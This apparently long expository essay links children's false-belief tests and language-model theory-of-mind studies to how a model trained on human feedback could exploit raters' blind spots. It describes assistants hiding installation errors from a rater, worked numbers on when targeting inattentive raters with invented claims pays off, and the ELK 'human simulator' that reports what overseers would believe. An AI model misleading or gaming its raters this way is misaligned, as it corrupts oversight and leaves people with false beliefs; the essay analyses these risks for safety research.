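# False-belief and knowledge-state tracking in language models, and what it takes to model a rater

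## The false-belief test and what a rater can miss

Theory of mind is the ability to track what others know, want and believe. Psychologists have tested it in children since the early 1980s, mostly with the false-belief task, in which the right answer depends on a character's mistaken belief rather than on the facts. More recently, researchers have given the task to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from huge collections of text to predict how a passage continues.

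The results matter outside psychology because, after a model has learnt from text, developers train it further on people's judgements of its answers. These raters cannot see or check everything. If a model could track what a particular rater has not seen or has got wrong, its answers could come to fit those gaps and mistakes.

### From judgement to reward

The best-known training method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People label a model's outputs by how well they match the behaviour the developer wants, and fine-tuning uses these labels to make preferred responses more consistent (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

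The model receives a prompt and writes an output. A rater, which can be a person or a program, judges the output, and the judgement becomes a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make outputs like the highly rewarded ones more probable and outputs like the poorly rewarded ones less probable. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that maps a prompt to an output. The loop repeats over many prompts, and since human judgement is slow and expensive, developers often hand part of the judging to an automated rater, called a grader. A grader can be a test script, another language model, or a reward model, which is trained to predict what human raters would say.

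The facts affect this loop only through the rater. Suppose a rater has to judge summaries of a 200-page report on a new drug but has read only the first 100 pages. Those pages describe promising laboratory work, and the rest describe a trial in patients that failed. Two summaries describe the laboratory work in identical words, but one says the trial failed and the other says it succeeded. The rater can check everything the summaries say about the laboratory work but nothing they say about the trial.

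A little notation makes the limit exact. Write *o* for the output and *k* for what the rater knows and assumes about the report when she judges. The reward is then some function of those two things:

r = f(o, k)

The reward does not depend on the unread pages. If someone swapped the second half of the report for one in which the trial succeeded, *k* would stay the same, and so would the reward for every possible summary. The reward therefore cannot measure how accurate a summary is about the second half. A second rater who had read the whole report would restore some of the signal, and so would a contradiction between the summary and the pages the first rater did read. Without either, errors about the second half are a blind spot for the first rater, meaning a kind of error she reliably fails to notice.

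If the summary with the invented success earns a good reward, training makes similar summaries more likely. Such a summary misleads the rater, which here means only that it leaves her with a false belief, whatever the cause or intent. The error may have started as a mistake.

### Two stories about wrong beliefs

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief task for children in 1983. Their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page reprints, describes two short sketches shown to children between three and nine. A protagonist put an object in one place and left, and the object was moved to another place while he was gone. The children had to point to where he would look for it when he returned.

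The child has seen the move and the protagonist has not, so the right answer is the original place. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed there in both sketches, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of this, because when four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of cases.

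Later in the sketches, the protagonist wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to deceive a rival about it. Children who had correctly said that he would search in the old place also worked out, 85% of the time, that he would send his friend there and his rival to the new place, where the object really was. The protagonist tries to deceive his rival but tells the truth, and a child can only predict this by starting from the protagonist's belief. His intent also differs from the effect of what he says, which is a reason to define misleading by its effect.

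Most later work uses a simpler version by Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in which Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves the chocolate to a box. Stories like this are called unexpected-transfer stories.

The other classic test is the unexpected-contents story, from *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, 1987). An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what it contains. The child says sweets. The experimenter reveals a pencil inside, closes the tube, and asks what someone who has not looked inside will think it contains, or what the child thought before seeing the pencil. Young children tend to say "a pencil". The false belief comes from a label here, and from old information in the transfer story. A rater can form a false belief in either way, by trusting a report's title or by remembering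 an earlier draft.

Perner and his colleagues considered four explanations for why three-year-olds fail the false-belief test: the child has a conceptual limitation, forgets the essential facts, does not understand the normal expectation that produces the false belief, or misunderstands the question. They favored a conceptual deficit. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, doubted that the task isolates one. To pass it, a child must follow two characters, grasp that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both places, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a task that involves no false belief, in which someone takes a photograph of a scene, rearranges the scene and asks what the photograph shows.

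Bloom and German still thought that passing the test meant something, even if failing did not. That seems fair for a two-year-old or a chimpanzee, but it is disputed for a language model, which may have read thousands of Sally stories.

### Why a true belief will not do

The requirement that a test involve a *false* belief came out of a debate about chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) argued that the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Their evidence, as Phillips and Norby recount in *Factive Theory of Mind*, was that chimpanzees could identify the solution to a problem that another agent faced. Several philosophers, including Dennett (1978) in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, replied in the same journal that a chimpanzee could do this just by knowing which solutions fit which problems, without representing the other agent's mind.

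Bloom and German give an example in which you know that chocolate is in a basket and see someone looking for food. You expect them to look in the basket, and you may well be right, but you could have predicted this from the chocolate's location alone, without considering what they believe. Once Anne has moved the chocolate to the box without Sally seeing, an observer who relies on its location will expect Sally to look in the box, while one who relies on her belief will expect her to look in the basket. To answer "basket" for the right reason, an observer must keep Sally's beliefs separate from their own.

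Dennett's example of children recognizing a false belief has them watching a puppet show rather than answering questions. *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations* (Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett, 2016) recounts the example. Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, who he thinks is inside it, and the children squeal because they saw her slip out.

The same logic applies to raters. Suppose a rater has read the entire report, and a model writes her an accurate summary. The summary fits both her knowledge and the facts, so it gives no evidence that the model represents the rater. An output can show whether the model follows her view of the report or the report itself only when the two differ.

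### Ignorance, false belief and preference

Phillips and Norby accept that logic but think the field drew too narrow a lesson from it. The philosophers needed a case where another agent's understanding differs from one's own, and either a false belief or ignorance can provide one. Phillips and Norby argue that people often care about what others know or have noticed, not what they falsely believe.

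One example is an experiment with free-ranging rhesus monkeys on an island off Puerto Rico. An experimenter set out two containers, each with a grape inside and bells on the lid. He had removed the ringers from one set of bells, so that container opened silently. When he put his head between his knees, 12 of the 14 monkeys that tried to steal a grape went for the silent container. When he watched them instead, 11 of 16 went for the noisy one. The monkeys seem to have preferred silence only when noise would have alerted him to something he did not already know. They did not have to represent a false belief to do this, yet their choices fit fairly well with what the experimenter could miss.

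Children show a similar ability long before they pass the Sally test. Bloom and German describe a study by O'Neill (1996) in which two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf while a parent was either present or absent. When the children later asked that parent for help, they named the toy and pointed to its place more often if the parent had been away. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2012) give a rough timetable from the research of the time: at around 18 months children understand that people's desires differ, at around two they can tell knowledge from ignorance, and at around four they understand that people's beliefs differ.

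That timetable is based on children's spoken or pointing responses. Using a subtler measure, Moll and colleagues found signs that even two-and-a-half-year-olds distinguish a false belief from ignorance. They staged puppet shows in which something happened to an object in a box, and coders who could not see the show recorded whether the child bit a lip, frowned or otherwise looked tense as the protagonist came back for the object. In the second of two experiments, with 32 children, one group looked tense in 41% of trials in which the protagonist held a false belief about the object and 9% of trials in which she had never seen what was in the box. A second group looked tense in 44% of false-belief trials and 6% of true-belief trials.

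The groups were small, with 16 in each, and the first experiment found no difference between the false-belief and true-belief conditions. The researchers attributed this to a puppet's spiteful sabotage, which they said was upsetting to watch in either condition. The difference appeared when they repeated the experiment with accidental damage.

In the example of the half-read report, the effect of the reward depends on whether the model is learning what the rater prefers or what she has read. She may like short paragraphs and a confident tone, and a summary with both will score better whether or not it is accurate. The model can learn these preferences without knowing what she has read.

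The rater has not read about the trial. If she has no view on how it went, the accurate summary and the invented one earn the same reward, so training favors neither.

Now suppose the cheerful first half has convinced her that the trial succeeded. Because of this false belief, the invented summary looks right to her and the accurate one looks like a mistake, so her ranking flips. Training on her judgement would then favour the error. Someone who knew only that she had stopped at page 100 could predict that she would miss a false claim, but they would need to know what she believes to predict which false claim she would reward over the truth.

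### Scoring a language model

A child can point. For a language model, researchers write the story out and get the answer in one of two ways.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, mainly use the model's probabilities. In their passages one character puts an object in a start location, say a box, and a second character moves it to an end location, say a basket. The first character is either there to see it or away. The passage then breaks off just before the place: "John looks for the book in the ...". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the researchers compare two of them:

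log odds = log p(start word) − log p(end word)

The value is positive when the model favours the box, which is right if John was away, and negative when it favours the basket, which is right if he watched. In an invented example, a model that gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10 has log odds of about +1.1 (in natural logarithms), and swapping the two probabilities gives −1.1.

This yields two measures. Accuracy is how often the log odds have the right sign, and sensitivity is whether they move when John's knowledge changes. A model with log odds of +2.0 whenever John was away and +0.5 whenever he watched would favour the box every time and score 50%, which is chance, but its probabilities would still respond to what John saw. Trott and colleagues report both measures for 41 models with public parameters, 14 of which passed the test for sensitivity.

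The other way is to ask a question and read the reply, which the same researchers also tried with models tuned to follow instructions. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, and it works when a developer does not reveal the probabilities. But it loses information, because a near miss and a confident error look the same. Wording also affects the results. In the sentence-completion version, people and, on average, models leaned further towards the start location when the last sentence said John "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said he "looks for" it, though the events were the same.

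A model can answer correctly by either method using a shortcut, a surface rule that doesn't track anyone's belief. For example, the story might end, "Anne moves the chocolate to the box and leaves the basket empty. Sally comes back." A model that repeats the last place named will say "basket" and pass. If Sally watches the move instead, the same rule still gives "basket", which is now wrong.

Trott and colleagues designed their passages to guard against this particular rule, so repeating the last place named is right for exactly half of them. Each passage names both places twice. They vary which place comes first, which comes last, what the character saw and the wording of the final sentence, which gives 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios, or 192 passages.

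Balancing the order of the places controls only for order. A model might still have learned that in such stories, a character who leaves the room usually looks in the old place. Belief tracking means computing the answer from what the character had access to, so that the answer changes when that access changes, however the story conveys it.

This raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. Do language models track beliefs, or do they pass these tests by shortcuts? And how much tracking does a model need to fit an output to a rater's blind spot? The rater who stopped at page 100 may reward the invented trial result whether or not anything in the model represents her unread pages. Fitting an output to her blind spot could therefore take much less tracking than the false-belief task suggests, depending on how much a system has to know about this particular rater.

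## How much a system must know about a rater to exploit a blind spot

How much a policy must know about a rater depends on how widely raters share the same blind spot. If every rater stops at page 100 of the drug report, a summary with an invented trial success gets high ratings from all of them, and the policy doesn't need to tell them apart. If only a few stop there, the policy does better if it can identify those few. If each rater skips different pages, it does better still by working out what the current rater has missed.

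A policy can have four levels of information about a rater. At the first, it has none. The second is rater type, a category the policy recognises from cues without information about what its members know. The third is rater access, which is what this particular rater has seen or can check. The fourth is rater belief, which is what she thinks is true, including anything she is wrong about.

| Information about the rater | What it makes possible | What it cannot do |
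|---|---|---|
| None | One summary for everyone, with an error that most raters miss | Vary the error from rater to rater |
| Rater type | An invented ending only for raters who look like skimmers | Cope with a kind of rater that training never included |
| Rater access | An error in whichever pages this rater skipped | Predict which error she would prefer to the truth |
| Rater belief | An error that agrees with what she wrongly believes | Protect the error if she checks it before judging |

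### When every rater misses the same thing

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the mathematical case for the lowest level. It analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback when the rater sees only part of what happens.

Write *s* for the full course of events and *o* for what the rater observes of it. Each course of events has a true return G(s), the total reward it would earn if she saw everything. Since she sees only *o*, she forms a belief B(s | o), which spreads probability over the courses of events that she thinks might lie behind it. Her estimate V(o) is the average of G under that belief. When she compares two attempts, she tends to prefer the one with the higher estimate:

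P(prefers o to o′) = σ(β(V(o) − V(o′)))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and a larger β makes her choices more consistent.

The standard training algorithm treats these choices as if she had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it recovers her estimate V(o) instead of G(s). Lang and colleagues call the recovered function G_obs(s). A policy π trained on G_obs will maximise J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over everything the policy does, but the developer wanted it to maximise J(π), the average of G.

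In their main example, an assistant installs Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs them, and the rater reads the log. If the CUDA installation fails, the log shows an error message unless the assistant has added a short command that discards errors. A log with no mention of CUDA could therefore mean that the assistant skipped the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, she prefers this log to one that shows the error, and training teaches the assistant to discard errors. In an experiment with a simulated rater, the assistant switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly where the theory predicted.

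Two quantities measure how far off she is:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), the overestimation error

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)), the underestimation error

Averaging each over what a policy does gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if the rater overestimates it more (a higher Ē⁺) and it scores better on the measure used in training (a higher J_obs). Lang and colleagues take the word "deceptive" from a definition that counts any systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it is intended.

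A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J. The rater underestimates it less, but the policy performs worse because it gives up too much to inform the rater. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets her advisor for an hour a week. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and then discuss next steps, but she spends the whole hour on last week's work, which leaves the advisor better informed but is a worse use of the time.

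Their theorem compares two policies. One, π_obs, is optimal for J_obs but not for J. The other, π*, is optimal for J but not for J_obs. Relative to π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. This follows from the definitions in a few lines. For any policy,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

because the two errors together make up the difference between G_obs and G. Now π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* and a lower J, so the left side is larger for π_obs, and the right side must be larger too. That requires a larger Ē⁺ or a smaller Ē⁻. A larger Ē⁺ along with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a smaller Ē⁻ along with the lower J is overjustification.

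The policy in this proof is only a rule that maps the state of the environment to a choice of action. The rater's belief B affects the policy only through the reward. The assistant learns to discard errors because doing so earned more reward, and it doesn't need to represent the rater, her log, or her trust in a log that shows no errors.

The result rests on several assumptions. The same events must always look the same to the rater, although different events may look alike. There is one rater with fixed values, who makes unlimited comparisons and whose choices follow the formula above, which Lang and colleagues grant is unrealistic for actual people. The assumptions also exclude systems that tell the rater how their actions turned out, which is close to what a summary does. The theorem concerns perfectly optimised policies and gives no minimum size for the inflation, so it shows the direction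 of the incentive but not how far a real model will follow it.

The incentive also depends on the rater not knowing what the policy does. If she knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about the environment, J_obs would equal J. A rater who had learnt that this assistant discards errors would mark down a log that shows no errors.

A policy can exploit a rater's blind spot without a model of the rater, but the developer may need one to prevent this. Lang and colleagues tested training that accounted for the simulated rater's beliefs in four settings where standard training had gone wrong. It found the truly optimal policy in three, but they attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback in that setting still left room for a wrong answer.

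### When only some raters miss it

Lang and colleagues model a single rater, which is a good approximation of a group who share the same blind spot. But real raters have different blind spots, and an error that some miss will displease others.

Suppose the raters of the drug summaries are of two kinds, half-readers who stopped at page 100 and full readers. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Everyone approves an honest summary 60% of the time. Half-readers approve the summary with the invented trial success 90% of the time, and full readers 10% of the time. If half-readers make up a share *h* of the raters, the invented summary's average approval is

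0.9h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.1 + 0.8h

which passes 0.6 when *h* passes 0.625. A policy that cannot tell the raters apart gains by inventing a success for everyone only if more than 62.5% of them are half-readers.

If half-readers are 2% of raters, the same share as the vulnerable users in a training experiment discussed later, the invented summary would win 11.6% approval overall, against 60% for the honest one. Training without any cue about who is rating would therefore strongly favor honesty.

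A sufficiently accurate cue changes this. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 raters are half-readers, and a cue in the prompt classifies 99% of each group correctly. It flags 1,980 half-readers and, by mistake, 980 full readers. About 67% of the flagged raters are half-readers, which is above the 62.5% threshold. If all 2,960 flagged raters receive the invented summary, about 1,880 approve it, compared with 1,776 who would have approved the honest one.

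A cue that is 95% accurate flags 1,900 half-readers and 4,900 full readers, so only about 28% of the flagged raters are half-readers. The policy would do better to ignore the cue, because the invented summary wins about 2,200 approvals from the flagged raters, and the honest one would have won 4,080.

The cue's overall accuracy matters less than how much more common it is among half-readers than among full readers. If half-readers are 2% of raters, the cue must be about 82 times as common among them as among full readers. A remark such as "I only got to page 100" could reach that ratio even if only one half-reader in ten makes it, as long as no more than about one full reader in a thousand does. If half-readers were 20% of raters, the required ratio would be less than seven.

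Targeting may increase approvals and still be hard to learn. The 99% cue yields about 104 extra approvals per 100,000 summaries, because flagged raters approve the invented summary 63.5% of the time and the honest one 60%. By a standard statistical calculation, detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 3,000 judgements of each kind of summary, all from the 3% of raters whom the cue flags. Training works from the same noisy judgements, though it is not a statistical test. Rare blind spots are safer than common ones because exploiting them requires a more accurate cue and there is less feedback to learn it from.

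In everything described so far, the policy needs to know only the rater's type. The cue could be a phrase, the time of day or the name of the rater's employer. The policy has to associate that cue with a preference for invented endings, but it doesn't have to represent the fact that the rater has not read the second half. This also limits the policy, because the association doesn't help with a rater who read the second half and skipped the first. It may do harm if she shares a cue with the raters who skipped the second half.

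### Ten sections, read or unread

Suppose the report has ten sections and the prompt lists which ones the rater opened. Each section was either opened or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. A policy that treats each pattern as a separate type of rater must learn separately which of ten possible errors each type will let through. If 20,000 judged summaries are spread evenly across the patterns, the policy has about 20 to learn from for each type.

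A rater will not catch an error in a section they have not read. This one rule covers every pattern of reading, including those that never came up in training, and all 20,000 judgements provide evidence about it.

The figure of 1,024 somewhat overstates the case for such a rule, though. A policy could instead learn ten small rules, one for each section, such as "if section 7 is not on the list, errors in section 7 are safe". If each section is unread half the time, the policy can learn each rule from about 10,000 judgements by raters who skipped that section. The ten rules would cover every pattern in this report, including unseen ones, without the policy having any general idea of what reading does.

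They would stop working once the details changed. A new report might have fourteen sections on another subject. A rater who skips section 7 but reads a colleague's notes on it will catch the error. Another who opens section 7 on a phone that fails to load the main table will miss an error in that table, even though the section is on her list. To get these cases right on the first attempt, a policy has to work from what the rater has taken in, however the prompt conveys it. Access tracking therefore matters most in situations that training did not cover, and that is also where to look for evidence of it. A policy that has had plenty of feedback on a fixed set of situations can do well with much less knowledge of the rater.

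### Is that still only a rule about behaviour?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that none of it involves modelling another mind. "Raters approve errors in sections they have not read" describes how raters behave, and a policy could use that pattern without any concept of knowledge or belief. Animal cognition researchers have debated the same point for decades.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, are sceptical that chimpanzees explain behaviour by mental states. They think chimpanzees go beyond reacting to stimuli by forming *behavioural abstractions*, which are general categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", with expectations about what usually follows.

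Their test case is a set of experiments by Hare, Call and Tomasello on competition for food. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter hid food in one of two cups. The subordinate, who was given a head start, often went for the food when only she had watched it being hidden, and less often when the dominant had watched too. She may have understood that seeing leads to knowing, but as Povinelli and Vonk point out, she could have done the same by expecting a dominant who was present and facing the food to go after it.

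In one of the experimenters' controls, a dominant watched the hiding and a different dominant then appeared at the door. The subordinate was bolder with the newcomer, but the behavioural rule also predicts this, since the newcomer had not been there. Povinelli and Vonk argue that no further control of this type can show whether the subordinate infers a mental state or follows a behavioural rule. An observer has to infer a mental state from something observable, such as where a face was pointing, and could make the same prediction from that observation alone.

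A similar dispute concerns infants. *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* (Apperly and Butterfill) describes an experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon in which 15-month-olds watched an actor see a slice of watermelon go into a green box. The slice then moved to a yellow box while a barrier blocked her view. The infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, as if this surprised them, and the pattern reversed when she had watched the move. Perner and Ruffman replied that the infants might be following the rule that "people look for objects where they last set eyes on them."

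A close equivalent of that rule for raters is that they approve what agrees with the last thing they read on the subject. A policy that followed this rule would fit its errors to the pages a rater hadn't read and to the rater's outdated beliefs, without having any concept of belief.

The sceptic may be right that the policy's rule doesn't amount to a theory of mind, but the rule still exploits the rater's blind spot in all 1,024 patterns of reading. People may rely on such rules too. Andrews (2005) notes that, in Povinelli and Vonk's view, humans, like chimpanzees, predict others' behaviour mainly from behavioural abstractions, and reason about mental states only for some new predictions.

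A rule's input matters much more. "Repeat the last place named" depends only on the order of words in a story, so its answer is the same whether or not Sally watches the move. Perner and Ruffman's rule depends on what Sally saw, so its answer changes if she misses the move. That is enough to count as belief tracking under the definition given earlier, even if it would not satisfy Povinelli and Vonk.

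One proposed experiment might show whether a chimpanzee uses her own experience of seeing to judge what others can see. She tries on two buckets, a red one that leaves her in the dark and a blue one that she can see through. Later she meets people wearing the buckets, which she has never seen anyone do, and has to choose whom to beg for food. If she chooses the person in the blue bucket, she is probably drawing on her own experience, because she has had no chance to learn how people with buckets on their heads behave. Even this result may not settle the question, since she might only have learnt that a gaze can pass through the blue bucket.

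One could build a version for a language model. The experimenter would let the model work in both modes of a document viewer, where the modes have meaningless names and one silently drops every table. The experimenter would then tell the model only which mode a rater had used. If the model put more of its errors in tables when the rater had used the mode that drops them, it could not have learned to do so from past raters' behaviour.

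### When ignorance is not enough

Tracking what a rater has read may be easier than tracking what she wrongly believes. A system can track her knowledge by marking which parts of its own picture of the world she also has. This works because knowledge is *factive*, meaning that a person can only know what is true. To track a false belief, the system must record something that contradicts its own picture and keep the two separate.

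In *Knowledge before belief* (2021), Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argued that the ability to attribute knowledge is more basic than the ability to attribute belief. Part of the support is that children seem to acquire the concept of knowledge first, whereas they should acquire the concept of belief first if it were an ingredient of the concept of knowledge. Antilici, in *Knowledge First*, traces this point to the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Further support is that people seem to attribute knowledge faster and more automatically than belief. Westra, in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, finds this convincing but objects that Phillips and colleagues do not explain why it happens. Rakoczy and Proft, in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, answer "yes and no", because a basic notion of knowledge may come first, but perhaps not the mature adult one.

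If the two abilities are separate, a model could be good at working out what a rater has missed but poor at working out what she wrongly believes. It would lose little reward from this weakness with a rater who has no view about the trial, because she rewards honest and invented summaries alike. The model gains by inventing only if the error appeals to her for some other reason, perhaps because she likes good news, and it can learn that as an ordinary preference.

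A rater who wrongly believes the trial succeeded will prefer the response with the error, and if half-readers shared this belief, that would explain their approval rates in the numerical example. But the policy in that example needed only a cue that the rater was a half-reader. If all raters of one type share a false belief, agreeing with it earns reward from raters of that type, and the policy can learn this pattern without representing what they believe.

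Suppose instead that three raters all stopped at page 100. One has seen a press release announcing success, another has heard that the trial ended because of side effects, and the third has heard nothing. Different errors would please the first two, but a policy that has information only about which pages they read will treat all three alike. It can do better if it also has information about who saw the press release and who heard the rumour, because the rule about the last thing a rater read then picks the right error for each of them.

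A real representation of belief would therefore help when a rater's view is more than a copy of something she came across. For example, she may have inferred that success was likely because the laboratory work went well, misremembered a figure, or failed to connect two facts she had read.

Apperly and Butterfill's account of human mindreading, which proposes that people have two systems, bears on the last of these cases. One system is fast and undemanding but inflexible, and it tracks "belief-like states". The other develops later, takes effort and can handle beliefs in general. They base the proposal on research into how people process number. Infants of 14 months who see one, two or three objects go into a box tend to search for that many, but after seeing four they tend to search only once. Adults who have to judge number at a glance show much the same limit. Apperly and Butterfill call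 this a *signature limit*, because the pattern of failure reveals which system is at work.

*How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, by Butterfill and Apperly, describes how a fast system might track what others perceive and know, and many of their false beliefs, without representing these as perceptions, knowledge or beliefs. In a Sally story, a record of who last saw which object where would be enough. According to *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, by Low, Apperly and colleagues, infants, children and adults share this fast system, and only a separate, flexible system works with full *propositional attitudes*, attitudes to a particular claim, such as believing that the trial succeeded.

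One candidate for the signature limit involves things that have two names or descriptions. Apperly and Butterfill note that children do not pass tasks that require them to see that a belief covers only some features of a thing until they are five or six. A rater may have read that a compound called X-12 harmed patients without knowing that X-12 is the drug this report refers to by its brand name. A system that records which facts she has seen about each substance would count her as informed about the harm, but she would miss a false claim that the branded drug is safe. A policy with only a minimal theory of mind would exploit her ignorance of every page she had not read but overlook this blind spot, so a case like hers could help show which kind of tracking a model has.

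### Simulating the rater

A system could also exploit a blind spot by computing what the rater would conclude and giving that as its answer. The idea comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor uses camera footage and a plan of action to predict what the camera will show next. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would look fine, but the predictor must have accounted for the tampering to get the video right.

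The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people can see what happened and label the right answer, and hope it stays honest in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person who saw the video and the plan would believe, and reports that. Both answer "yes" when the diamond is there and the camera works. When the diamond is gone but a camera fault that nobody could detect hides the loss, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

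The human simulator models what raters believe. It does not need to distinguish between raters, because everyone who labels a case sees the same video and plan. To work for the ten-section report too, it would need information about what each rater had read.

One reason training might favour the human simulator is that the labels record human judgements, which the simulator reproduces. If people got three training labels in a hundred wrong in a predictable way (an invented figure), the direct translator would be marked wrong on those three and the human simulator on none. If the labels contained no errors, the two reporters would score the same, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which of them training would find.

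With a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be simpler than the direct translator, so penalising complexity might not break the tie in the direct translator's favour. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, but that model does not have to grow with the predictor, because the people stay the same. The direct translator has to convert the predictor's concepts into ours, so it may have to grow as the predictor becomes larger and stranger.

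Training might instead penalise computing time, because the human simulator has to work out what a human would conclude for every question, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's computation. Christiano and colleagues find this more promising, but only if the training questions are hard enough that simulation takes a lot of computation.

Better labels can rule out some reporters that imitate human observers, but not all of them. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that other people would miss, and then label the cases truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who patiently checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right, but would still miss a trick that no person could think of. For the drug report, the equivalent is to have full readers judge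 some of the summaries. This would expose errors about the trial, except those that even a full reader would miss.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original report, considers rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. The human simulator could get round this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. It would then answer as if that situation were the true one.

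Christiano and colleagues show that good scores on questions people can check do not distinguish an honest reporter from one that tells people what they would have concluded themselves. None of this is evidence that trained models contain human simulators. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, however rare. They also assume, for simplicity, that both the predictor and the people reason over a tidy network of linked probabilities, which no real model does.

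Their human simulator also needs a model of people, which a reporter trained only on videos of a vault would have to build from the labels. A language model has already learnt to predict a vast amount of human writing, including a great deal about who knew what and who was mistaken, so it may start with much of what a simulator needs.

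## What false-belief stories show, and the case for shortcuts

Since 2023, researchers have studied whether language models pass false-belief tests by tracking beliefs or by using shortcuts. They change a detail in a false-belief story and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most capable models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but make mistakes when the tests are changed in simple ways. Researchers still disagree about what these mistakes mean.

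### Forty new stories

A model may answer a Sally story correctly by remembering it, because its training text contained the test or something very close to it. Researchers call this problem contamination. Michal Kosinski tried to rule it out in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). According to Keller and Eisenmann, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do.

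*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, by Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, reprints one of the stories. A container of ice cream in a freezer is labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted with her find. The model has to choose "ice cream" or "jam" to complete a sentence about what Anna loves eating. The right answer is "jam", because that is what Anna thinks she has found. GPT-4 solved this task 90% of the time.

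A model could also answer "jam" by copying the label, so Kosinski added matched controls. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) reuse his template and describe it in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. Besides answering the false-belief question, the model has to identify what is really in the container, what an informed character would believe, and what a character who finds the container open would believe. Further versions swap the right answers. A model fails the open-container question if it always copies the label, the false-belief question if it always names the real contents, and the swapped versions if it just associates freezers with ice cream.

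These controls rule out several simple strategies. But they change what the character knows only by opening the lid or informing her. People can find out what is in a container in many other ways, and the next round of tests included some of them.

### The see-through bag

Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) kept the outline of the stories but changed details that determine what the character believes. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she thinks it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn.

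Several inferences follow from that one word, and a human reader may make them without noticing. The character can see through the bag, so when she looks at it to read the label, she also sees what is inside. She recognises popcorn and trusts her eyes over the label, so she believes the bag holds popcorn, and no one in the story is mistaken any more. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, still gave a probability of 95% to the contents named on the label.

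In other alterations, the character could not read the label or had filled the container herself. In the transfer stories, Ullman put the object *on* a box, where anyone could see it, instead of *in* it, or asked about the person who had moved it. GPT-3.5 often passed the original and failed the altered version.

Natalie Shapira, Mosh Levy and colleagues then applied the alterations systematically to Kosinski's stories in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Although GPT-4 had done well on the original stories, it answered correctly only 18.8% of the time when the container was transparent, the same as GPT-3.5. Guessing between the two foods would have scored 50%.

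A score that far below chance means the models were biased towards the label. Ullman and Shapira's group took this as a sign of shallow rules. On their reading, the model matches the story to a familiar type and gives that type's usual answer, so its earlier successes depended little on what Anna could see.

### Which step goes wrong

Pi and colleagues thought the same failure could have a narrower cause. If a model misses any step from "transparent" to "she believes it is popcorn", it will answer with the label, even if it handles beliefs well in general. They added the missing steps to the transparent-container stories one at a time. They gave each model every version of the 14 stories 20 times.

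| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognises what it *says* | not tested | 27% |
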